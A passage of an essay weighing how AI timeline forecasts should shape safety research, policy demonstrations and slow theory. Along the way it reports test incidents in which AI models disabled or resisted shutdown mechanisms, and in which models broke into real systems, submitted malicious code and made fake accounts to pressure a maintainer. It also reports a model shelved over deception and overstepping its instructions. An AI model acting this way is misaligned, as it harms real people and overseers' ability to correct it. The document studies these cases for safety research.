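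Both of these statements come from one company, and Anthropic has published a shorter forecast than either. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, notes that Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. A safety team that believed this would have had little reason to pursue any project that needed more than two years to become useful.

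### From a result to a working safeguard

A technique reduces risk only after a developer uses it. The researcher first has to show that it works on a model close to the company's best. Engineers then have to make it cheap and dependable enough to run alongside that model, and someone with authority has to accept the cost. Hobbhahn acknowledges that his thought experiment skips this last step. He wants companies to accept up to double the usual running costs in return for readable reasoning, or up to five times when the stakes are high. But he admits that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might refuse this too.

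Complicated methods do badly at this stage. Google DeepMind's team found that each extra layer of complexity adds settings to adjust and places for bugs, especially in a system that has to run all the time. "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it," they warn. They recommend trying the simplest method first and aim to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working.

Researchers inside a developer can get through these steps faster. They can test an idea on the newest model before its release, study its training records, use far more computing power, and talk to the engineers who would have to install the result. They can also have data that outsiders lack. Hobbhahn, for example, would like someone to look for scheming in 100 million real model responses, which he thinks would take little effort and teach a great deal, but only a company with enough users has those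 responses.

Researchers at an AI company have only an outsider's access to other companies' models. When Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism during a test, the company's researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. It complied every time once they stated clearly that shutdown came first. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. The DeepMind researchers could guess at the cause but could not properly investigate it, because those models are closed.

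People working inside a company still face some lag. Hobbhahn wanted companies to give their security staff new models about three months before release to strengthen the company's defences. He guessed that most did not, and blamed inertia and internal politics. An outsider with a simple method may sometimes have an easier time than an insider whose project needs approval from several departments.

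Suppose a researcher inside an AI company and one outside it each need four months to develop a technique. The insider's company adopts it two months later, while the outsider needs another eight months to persuade a company and get the technique installed. If the critical period is equally likely to begin at any point in the next two years, the insider's technique has a 75% chance of being in use by then, and the outsider's has a 50% chance. If the period is equally likely to begin at any point in the next 20 years, the chances are 97.5% and 95%, so the insider's advantage almost disappears.

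Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for working inside a developer, if the researcher can join one quickly. A year-long job search would take more time than the shorter adoption lag saves. However, an outsider's technique may reach more companies. In the two-year example, a published technique that two equally important developers adopt after eight months has a higher expected value than one that stays inside a single company.

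## The case for demonstrations that could change policy quickly

Hobbhahn's plan works only if companies are willing to carry it out, but companies worry about their competitors, and governments have other priorities. Willingness to act may be scarcer than techniques. If so, the best research to do in a short time is whatever leads a developer or a government to act.

A decision can do things that a single technique can't. A developer that cancels a release prevents all the harm the release would have done, including harm that nobody knows how to prevent otherwise. A law can bind companies that would never have adopted a safeguard voluntarily. A decision can also extend *T*, the time until the critical period. The lag rule treats *T* as fixed, so a researcher can only look for projects that fit into it. If governments halted AI development, every slow project would be more likely to finish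 in time.

The six-year project from the earlier example is worth 4 if it finishes in time, and it has a 10% chance of doing so. Suppose a demonstration adds five percentage points to the chance of a long halt, and the project is certain to finish if the halt happens. The project's chance of finishing rises to 14.5%, which adds 0.18 to its expected value. If the field has three such projects, the demonstration adds 0.54 in total, slightly more than the value of the two-year project (0.5). But five points is a lot to expect from one experiment. If it added only one point, the field would need 15 such projects to get the same benefit.

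### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on alignment since about 2003, is the clearest example of an organisation acting on this kind of argument. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until scientists understood much better how to make it safe. It would continue some alignment research, but had become more pessimistic that this would succeed in time unless policy slowed AI down.

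MIRI had been losing hope in its own technical work for years. Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, which made the remaining time look shorter. Politicians and the public were also taking the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week. Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was.

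MIRI still thought policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to work than any other plan it knew of. Someone with more faith in technical methods could therefore agree with everything MIRI said about politicians and keep doing technical work. One defender of the new strategy acknowledged this in the discussion below the announcement. He was confident that researchers wouldn't solve alignment in time, but said he would be much less keen on government intervention if he weren't.

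MIRI changed course because it expected technical alignment work to take much longer than the time available, though its timelines were not especially short. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, think the necessary research could take decades. A researcher who expects AGI in two years, but thinks two years of good engineering would make it safe, has less reason to make the same change.

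Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote. Over the next one to three years, she expected more impact from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation. She wanted to present technical evidence, ideally from experiments, to regulators, government advisers and companies, whereas MIRI planned to present philosophical arguments to the public.

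Thiergart's position is closer to the case for demonstrations than MIRI's own. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it was not building demonstrations of frightening capabilities because the work didn't suit its strengths, other people were already doing it, and MIRI thought nobody could demonstrate the worst capabilities until it was too late. It did support people who demonstrate earlier, milder versions. But an official who sees a model deceive a programmer must still be persuaded by argument that a later model could do something far worse.

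A commenter worried that MIRI could lose credibility on other risks if it built its message around the difficulty of alignment and the field then appeared to make progress. Experimenters face less of this risk, because a finding about one model remains true even if later models behave better. Policy work can also take a long time to build up. For example, MIRI had only two people on its communications team at the start of 2024, so it made growing the team a major focus.

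### From a result to a rule

For a demonstration to change how companies behave through the law, researchers must run the experiment, publish it and get the results to someone with the power to act. That person must decide to act, officials or legislators must write a rule and bring it into force, and companies must then comply. The payoff lag is the total time these steps take, so saving a month on the experiment makes little difference if the rule takes two years to write.

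An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, went through the first few steps quickly. AISI had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The attack failed and AISI found no real-world harm. Nobody had planned the incident as a demonstration, but officials had to respond to it much as they would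 to one.

Researchers have the most control over the first step. Sometimes the evidence already exists, and finding it takes the most time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the suspicious ones. Doing searches like this routinely could shorten the first step by months.

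Researchers can speed up publication by releasing the facts first and the analysis later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July, and AISI published an incident report on 4 August. A fuller study of the model's behaviour followed on 23 October. Researchers can also share findings with a developer before publication if the developer invites them to test a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, has sections on alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works.

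Researchers don't make the policy decision, but they can answer the objections that would delay it. In this case, a sceptic could say that Mythos 5 believed its targets were part of a simulation. To study this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model did often conclude that its targets weren't real, but it gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, so a regulator would have little reason to treat this as one company's problem.

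Research can probably save the most time by getting the rule written beforehand. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", which is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They accept that there isn't enough political will for a halt now, so they mainly ask governments to keep the option open. They think building the switch would probably take months or more, even if world leaders decided on it tomorrow. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, including how to monitor computing power during a halt, how to use controls on specialised chips, and what companies and governments should do in an emergency. Officials won't have to work out during a crisis what researchers have already settled. OpenAI has taken up part of the subject by promising to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should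 slow or stop.

Research can help companies comply with a law sooner by giving them tools that already work, though it can do little about when the law takes effect, which legislators decide. In August 2026, OpenAI was expanding a monitoring system that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that has to invent such a system after a law passes will take longer to comply than one that can copy it.

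### How quickly developers and governments have acted

OpenAI has recently acted fast in two cases. On 7 August, it determined that its Astra models might have critical cyberattack abilities. By 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

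Regulators have taken months to act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month (cited in Reuters, December 2026).

New laws have taken longer still. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (TensorFeed). New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, and those audits begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

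| Case | Starting point | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI extends monitoring | 7 August 2026: finding about Astra's cyberattack abilities | New requirement in place by 18 August | 11 days at most |
| OpenAI cancels a release | Alignment tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Decision public on 28 September 2026 | Ahead of the planned October launch |
| UK AISI reports its incident | 28 July 2026: staff notice the problem | First report on 4 August, alignment study on 23 October | 1 week, then 12 weeks |
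| European Commission plans investigations | Late July 2026: AISI's incident and Anthropic's first disclosures | Press report of the plans on 4 December | About 4 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025: bill introduced | In force on 1 January 2026 | About 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025: bill introduced | In force on 1 January 2027 | About 22 months |
| Illinois audit duty | July 2026: bill signed | Audits begin in 2028 | At least 17 months from signing |

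These dates are evidence about speed, but they don't show that one event caused another. The Commission's reported plans concern incidents that both companies had disclosed, in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, and its test may have had nothing to do with the plans.

Even OpenAI's decisions had other possible causes. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the company had paused training of its most advanced models a week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The technology news site TechSpot reports that OpenAI's August slowdown came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. The link between tests and decision is clearest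 for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI cited the test results as its reason. But OpenAI ran those tests as part of its own release process, so they are weaker evidence of how it would treat an outside result.

The table also leaves out every experiment that nobody acted on, so it shows the speed of successes, not the typical speed. The times for the three laws start at the bill or the signature, so they leave out all the research and persuasion that came before. California's figure especially understates the time needed, because Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had introduced a stronger bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September. The effort took 23 months counted from that first bill.

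### Which decision to aim at

Suppose an experiment takes four months. A developer acts on it within another month, while a legislator needs two months to turn it into a bill, which then moves at California's or New York's pace. If the critical period is equally likely to begin at any point in the next two years, or in the next 20, the chances that the decision takes effect first are:

| Target | Total lag | Two-year horizon | 20-year horizon |
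|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's release decision | 5 months | 79% | 98% |
| A law at California's pace | 18 months | 25% | 93% |
| A law at New York's pace | 28 months | 0% | 88% |

Over two years, a law passed at California's pace would be a better target than the release decision only if it did a little over three times as much good. That is possible, since a law covers several companies and many models. Over 20 years, it would need to do only about 6% more good, and most laws worth passing would do that. Demonstrations are therefore better aimed at developers if timelines are short and at legislators if they are long. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a bill that starts now and moves at New York's pace will come into force after AI has replaced the best human researchers. If Ord's median of 2038 is right, it will come into force about ten years before that happens.

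Regulators who already have the powers they need fall somewhere in between. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, August 2026). The Commission can consider investigations within months because the EU has already finished the slow work of passing the law, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. Existing laws can also help regulators learn about incidents sooner. From January, New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. By contrast, OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

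Thiergart's forecast has held up fairly well. Within three years of her footnote, a leading developer had cancelled a release over alignment tests. The new state laws mostly require documents, reports and audits, far less than the halt MIRI wants.

But a company can reverse a decision as quickly as it made it. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve the model, but that nobody should rely on companies to keep making such choices, because they lose money by waiting and their competitors may not wait. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. So the cancellation led only to a delay of weeks and whatever fixes OpenAI made in that time.

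Cancelling a public release also leaves the model inside the company, where it could still help build its successors. For someone worried about AI that automates research, the decision to let staff use a model may matter more than the decision to sell it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places alignment testing at this internal stage. A researcher who wants to influence the decision about internal use has to produce results earlier, and will probably need to work at the company or have an agreement with it.

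### If governments are not ready to listen

The political climate may be unfavorable to quick policy change. Someone who thinks the current US administration is unusually unlikely to listen to AI safety advocates should expect national policy work to have most of its effect under a later one. The next president takes office in January 2029, and a federal bill introduced then, moving at California's pace, would come into force in early 2030. On this view, policy research aimed at Washington is useful mainly if timelines are long, even if the experiments can be run quickly.

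The objection is weaker against work aimed at developers, American states or the EU, which don't have to wait for a new president. An administration that ignores advocates might also respond to an incident, and a slow takeoff would leave more time for one to happen. MIRI similarly thought in 2024 that even if policymakers weren't receptive yet, the groundwork would be there to build on if a major but survivable disaster alarmed them.

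Demonstrations go out of date faster than groundwork, though. The misbehaviour of a 2026 model probably won't persuade an official in 2029, and researchers could repeat the experiment on a newer model in a few months. A tested method for monitoring computing power, or a draft treaty that lawyers have already criticised, would take much longer to produce from nothing. If governments won't act for several years, it makes sense to do this design work now, run experiments for the developers who can act on them, and leave demonstrations for politicians until governments are closer to acting.

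## The case for slow conceptual work whatever the timelines

Hobbhahn and Thiergart both set their priorities by asking how much time was left. In a short post, *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the answer should rarely change what researchers work on (johnswentworth, 2022).

He estimates that at any time, a team could take the field's best current idea, implement it, run some basic tests and deploy it within about 18 months. Six months would probably be enough, but he allows for overruns. If takeoff is more than 18 months away, researchers still have time to look for a better idea, so they should work on their basic understanding of the problem.

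Wentworth would invest heavily in recruitment and mentoring if AGI is more than about five years away. A brilliant student may need three to five years of study before making important progress, while an experienced person can contribute now but may already be near their best. Wentworth accepts that whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away may matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival, but he thinks it changes few decisions.

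His claim is only about timelines, so someone could accept all of it and still choose projects based on how fast they expect takeoff to be. He also says long-term research needn't be conceptual, because experiments and engineering may be the best way to understand the foundations. So his argument for long-term research isn't enough to justify theory in particular.

### Ideas that need many years

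The main objection in the comments came from a user called sudo, who thought many alignment ideas are worth developing only if there is enough time. For example, work on defining agency might be hugely useful but only after many years, while better ways of confining an AI system might provide a few extra weeks. Sudo compared this with self-driving cars. A company that wants an impressive demonstration soon will use special road markings, detailed maps and hand-written rules for awkward cases, but one that wants cars to drive anywhere will work on better general learning systems.

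Wentworth called this a crux. He expects the foundational progress that matters to come from "convergent subproblems", or obstacles that block many approaches at once. Solving one helps several quicker projects, so the work brings benefits before it is finished. His example was his own work on abstraction, which grew out of questions about the theory of agents but might also help people build interpretability tools. If work on agency doesn't address a shared obstacle, he doubts that it is on the right path.

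Suppose a theoretical programme takes 20 years and AGI arrives after ten. The programme has delivered half its value by then if it produces useful results at a steady rate, but nothing if it is useless until the last theorem is proved. In the second case, the programme may be worth starting if AGI is 30 years away, but not if it is 10 years away. Wentworth's claim therefore holds for theory that regularly produces useful results along the way, but fails for theory that has to be complete before anyone can use it. A researcher often can't tell in advance which kind a programme will be.

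Another commenter, jacob_cannell, argued that short timelines imply the early theory is already finished. In his analogy, others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers tested their flyers, so by then it was too late to influence the aeroplane by working on basic theory. He thought it was probably unwise to begin a research career that will produce nothing for five years if AGI is less than ten years away. But his analogy is with the theory needed to build AI, and the theory needed to align it could be further behind.

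Daniel Paleka suggested that timelines also matter because the first dangerous systems may not resemble current ones if AGI takes 10 to 30 years. Methods for interpreting today's models might then fail completely. Wentworth agreed that the design of the first dangerous systems matters a great deal, but thought people should study directly what it will be instead of inferring it from a date. Adam Jermyn replied that the date itself is evidence about the design. In his example, if humanity permanently lost the ability to make computer chips, AGI would take much longer, and researchers would have time to invent designs that nobody can build today.

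Nathan Helm-Burger accepted most of Wentworth's premises but rejected the conclusion. In *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* (Helm-Burger, 2022), he argued that because there might be as little as five years left, mentoring and research with many sequential steps had lower expected value. He is clearly right that short timelines lower the value of such work, but the size of the reduction matters too. He put the chance of a sudden, explosive takeoff within five years at roughly 5%. On its own, that would take only 5% off the value of a five-year project, which would change few choices between projects.

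The same calculation comes out differently in December 2026. Wentworth told sudo that timelines do matter if there is a nontrivial chance of takeoff within around 18 months, which now means by mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast falls within that period. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from earlier in 2026, is more cautious, but it raises the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Under Wentworth's rule, either forecast means someone should now be putting the best available idea into use. Only a much later forecast, like Ord's, comes close to the situation Wentworth was writing about.

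### The dispute over forecasting itself

If dates rarely change decisions, studying them may not be worth much effort. Ivan Vendrov suggested under Wentworth's post that another hour of forecasting would now do less good than an hour on other questions. He guessed that timelines had received so much attention because many people use them to decide whether to work on AI safety at all. Once surveys and reports have shown that AGI could plausibly arrive this century, further ones will persuade few of the remaining sceptics. Much policy work also seems worth doing at any plausible date, such as improving how companies assess risks or getting capable people into government.

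Zach Stein-Perlman answered that people in policy consider timelines quite relevant to their decisions. He also worried that readers would stretch Wentworth's claim about alignment research into the much broader claim that timelines don't matter for strategy. When Wentworth asked which policy decisions depended on timelines, Steven Byrnes referred him to comments by Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI. Shulman argued that if AGI is twice as likely to arrive in the period when a very expensive project would be useful, a funder can justify spending twice as much on it, which can decide whether the project goes ahead.

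One such project would be to buy up the world's AI chips, or the companies that make them. Wentworth thought this would make sense only if AGI were about five years away, because chip makers would raise their prices within months and increase production within about two years, and new companies would enter the market within about five. So even someone considering this plan wouldn't need to know whether AGI was 30 or 100 years away.

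Stein-Perlman has the stronger argument on policy, since current forecasts disagree about whether a new law could take effect in time. But Wentworth's reply identifies which forecasts are worth improving. Research that narrows the range for the next five years could redirect a lot of effort, while distinguishing 2070 from 2120 would change very little. Longer-range forecasts do matter for very slow projects, since a technology that needs 30 years of development has less than an even chance of being ready in time if the median forecast is 20 years away.

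### Problems that extra people can't hurry

*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (Dai, 2019) gives a stronger reason to begin theoretical work early. Wei Dai lists reasons to worry about AI now that apply even without "foom", the scenario in which a single AI system improves itself very rapidly and takes over the world. The economist Robin Hanson had written that foom was still the main reason to worry now. One of Dai's reasons is that giving an AI system the right values is an extra constraint on its design, and probably a demanding one. If the first human-level systems are built without this constraint, safer systems may never catch up with them.

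In the discussion that followed, Dai added that the safest approaches to alignment seem to require solving hard philosophical problems. One such problem might be how an AI system should act when people's values change or conflict. These problems could take a century to solve even if people start now, so it would be "pretty hopeless" to begin only after a clear ten-year warning. Dai also concluded that researchers should look for approaches that would be just as safe without solving these problems.

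This argument depends on what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that some work has to be done in sequence. Suppose the philosophical work takes 30 years and AGI arrives in 40. Researchers who start today would finish ten years before AGI, while those who wait for a warning that AGI is ten years away would complete only a third of the work.

Hanson replied that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not time, so society could save its money and spend it on a large push once the danger was visible. Several people in the discussion doubted this. One pointed out that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed from experience of software projects that output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, a field that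 grew from 10 people to 1,000 would work three times as fast, just enough to do 30 years of work in ten, while one that grew from 100 to 10,000 would only double its speed.

The second commenter also saw an exception: if the solution is a single breakthrough that a small team could make, many teams can try independently. If fifty teams each had a 2% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 64%. Extra people therefore help a lot with one hard insight, but much less with a chain of insights in which each depends on the last. Nobody has shown that alignment needs such a chain, though general relativity and much of pure mathematics suggest that deep theory often does.

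Even if it does, an early start makes the difference only if the work takes longer than the warning before AGI (otherwise people could have waited) and less time than remains until AGI (otherwise the early start fails too). Thirty years of sequential philosophy begun in 2026 would finish in 2056, too late for Ord's median of 2038, let alone for 2027. Serial depth is therefore a reason to start theory now in case AGI arrives late, but it justifies theory whatever the timelines only if partial results are useful. They might be if AI systems can take over an unfinished research agenda, as Nesov (2025) suggests in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*.

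### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson also doubted that solving hard philosophical problems would help much. He told Dai that people could do plenty of useful work on concrete variations once they could see the actual form of advanced AI systems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), he compared early field-building to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought it made sense to build a field just before using it, and that AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. He still wanted a few people to watch for signs that it was time to start, and said that "a dozen could be fine". A hundred might be justified if the subject also raised interesting questions for academics, as it had in decision theory.

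Hanson also argued on economic grounds that money invested now will grow, and that people will know more by the time they spend it. Dai replied that this works badly for talent, because a researcher who doesn't work on alignment today doesn't create more researchers for the future. He added that by the time the danger is obvious, a donor who saved will be adding to a fund that is already large. Hanson answered that people must be able to reallocate something, or there would be nothing to debate.

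He expected AI to take a long time for two reasons. Innovation usually consists of many small improvements, so he didn't expect AI to arrive suddenly. And when he asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in 20 years, their answers implied a much longer wait than the 40 or 50 years they gave when asked about AI in general. He told AI Impacts that extrapolating from past progress in this way works only while the tools, people and incentives stay similar.

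They did not stay similar, and Hanson's forecast looks much less plausible now. In 2019, he wrote in the exchange with Dai that "AGI isn't remotely close". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had estimated in an interview that there was a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years, and a 35% chance within 20. Hanson called these figures "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them. Although that bet would still be open until 2029, Christiano's figures now look moderate beside those of Lifland and colleagues. However, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from August, gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible, and notes that AI still struggles to run a business.

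In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022), Hanson asked why early work on controlling AI would be especially valuable unless progress came in unusually large jumps. A later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, still placed the next great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". But progress can be fast without large jumps if many small improvements arrive quickly. Companies have released a steady series of somewhat better models, much as he expected, yet forecasters have moved their dates earlier by years.

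Hanson was closer to right about the value of seeing real systems. Much of Hobbhahn's plan, such as keeping a model's written reasoning readable, relies on features of language models that researchers had not seen in 2019. But Hanson's advice depended on having enough warning. If ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was the signal, and Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the warning lasted about five years, half of what Dai had already considered hopeless. Hanson's test for field-building, that the time needed to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it, also gives a different answer with current forecasts. If advanced AI arrives between 2027 and 2038, 2019 was about the right time to start.

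### Working for the worlds where success is possible

Someone who expects AGI soon can still have reason to work on slow theory. They may think alignment will almost certainly fail whatever anyone does if AGI arrives in two years, but that there is time to succeed if it arrives in 20. On that view, they should work as though AGI will be late, even if it probably won't be, because that is when their work could make a difference.

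Suppose, for illustration, that early arrival is 70% likely and late arrival 30% likely. A researcher could do quick work that raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point if arrival is early, or slow work that raises it by 5 points if arrival is late. The expected gain is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points from the quick work and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points from the slow work, so the slow work is worth more than twice as much. It remains the better choice unless the chance of late arrival falls below one in six. Changing the other assumptions can also reverse the result.

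| Assumption | Quick work | Slow work |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Late arrival is only 15% likely | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Quick work gains 2.5 points, not 1 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Other people would achieve 3 of the 5 late points anyway | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The researcher could start the slow work later and still gain 4 of the 5 points | 0.7 | 0.3 |

On the first of these changes, the wager still holds under Ord's forecast, which gives about an even chance of arrival after 2038. Lifland and colleagues' forecast threatens it only if AI that hasn't arrived by 2028 is still likely to arrive in the few years after. Late arrival could also refer only to superintelligence. David Manheim commented on Nesov's post that superintelligence may be a long way off even if something close to AGI appears soon, and that aligning the earlier system doesn't necessarily solve the problem of aligning superintelligence.

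Pessimists are most likely to misjudge the size of the early gain. They may be right that early arrival would probably end badly, but the value of quick work depends on how much that work changes the odds. Raising the chance of success from 2% to 5% is a larger gain than raising it from 80% to 82%. Good plans are also harder to think of for a two-year deadline than for a 20-year one, and a researcher can mistake that difficulty for proof that no plan would help.

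Neglectedness also counts against the wager, and Forethought adds that the risk will probably be lower if AI comes late, which limits how much anyone can reduce it. A commenter on Dai's post had used similar reasoning to argue for the opposite of the wager, saying that if a gradual takeoff would attract ten times as much funding once the evidence was clear, people already concerned should prepare for a sudden one.

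Even after accounting for the extra years of growth and learning under longer timelines, Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can do direct work immediately should focus on scenarios where AI research is automated by about 2027. It favours a focus on around 2035 for funders, who could spend large sums more usefully by then. It also estimates that avoiding an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, partly because an early, fast takeoff is more likely to leave power in very few hands. The estimated value is lower for 2045 than for either earlier date, so a longer wait doesn't always strengthen the wager.

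The last row of the table weakens the case for slow work the most. If advanced AI doesn't arrive early, the researcher can still begin the slow work then, so the wager should count only what an early start adds. That may be very little for a project that a larger field could finish quickly in the 2030s, but it could be nearly all 5 points for a chain of theoretical steps that nobody can hurry. The choice also depends on the researcher's skills. A philosopher who would add only a tenth of a point by working on monitoring tools should choose theory even in the last row, where theory is worth 0.3 points and monitoring 0.07.

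## The case for dividing effort between early and late arrival

In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, Ord argues against planning around any single date. He wants the people working on AI risk to cover early and late arrival between them, while each person specialises in the work they are best placed to do. Under both the wager on late arrival and plans for a two-year deadline, a researcher instead picks one scenario and works as though it were true.

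### Why Ord wants wide forecasts

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people still disagree despite having the same evidence. Someone who puts most of their probability on a narrow range of years must think that experts whose estimates fall outside it are very unlikely to be closer to the truth. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer about half the time. AI researchers, economists and psychologists also know different things relevant to the arrival date. Economists, for example, have studied earlier waves of automation.

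His second reason is that most forecasters are very unsure. The research group Epoch AI collected leading forecasts in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Ord also divides Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts will arrive during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. On this forecast, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

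Rob Wiblin questioned this second reason when he interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, released in August. He suspected that the AI Futures Project's forecasters had modelled fast scenarios much more carefully than slow ones, so the late part of their distributions might be little more than an admission that they could be wrong. He also wondered what the late part represented, since a technical obstacle and a war that destroys civilisation would call for very different plans.

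Ord thinks few forecasters account for wars. He is more worried that many of them estimate when companies *could* build transformative AI rather than when they will. If governments agree on a moratorium, researchers have more time. A theorist who plans by the earlier date would abandon a project that the moratorium would have given them time to finish.

The argument from disagreement is weaker if some experts are more reliable than others. Todd found that AI experts had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred over 18 months, whereas events that company leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18. If a group keeps making the same error, a planner who gives its forecasts equal weight takes on part of that error. This is a reason to shift the whole distribution of arrival dates earlier, but near-term predictions are a poor reason to narrow it.

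### Hedging and betting

Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. Betting means acting as though early arrival were certain and leaving nobody to work on anything else.

Ord compares this to a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the eruption takes ten years and the town has only an evacuation plan, it will have wasted the time it could have spent building earthworks. The mayor shouldn't choose whichever date is most convenient or wait for the experts to agree. With AI, Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way, when only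 crude responses will be possible.

Ord thinks governments hedge far too little. People who already work on AI risk hedge strongly, and he worries that some have started to bet, although he admits it is hard to know everything the field is working on. He thinks the governments' mistake is much larger.

If advanced AI arrives late, the world will also have changed by then. Ord thinks that by 2035, US export controls may have helped China by giving it a reason to build its own chip industry. Other companies might lead, or national projects might have replaced private companies. If AI has caused double-digit unemployment, politicians could win votes by promising to slow it down. Planners who take this seriously should be more open to ideas that can't work today and less attached to methods that depend on today's companies and politicians. They should also avoid predictions that would discredit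 them if advanced AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030.

This argument is in tension with Ord's earlier idea of nearsightedness. The more the world of 2035 differs from today's, the less anyone can know what it will need. That counts against specialised preparation for 2035, but much less against work that would be useful in many possible futures, such as training good researchers or helping sensible people into government.

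### Projects that need five years or more

Ord's list of slow projects includes foundational research, education, field-building, starting an organisation, building a movement, making a major career change, and rising through a large organisation or government. Most of these are indirect, so a field that gave up all slow projects would lose much of its indirect work, along with its most ambitious theory.

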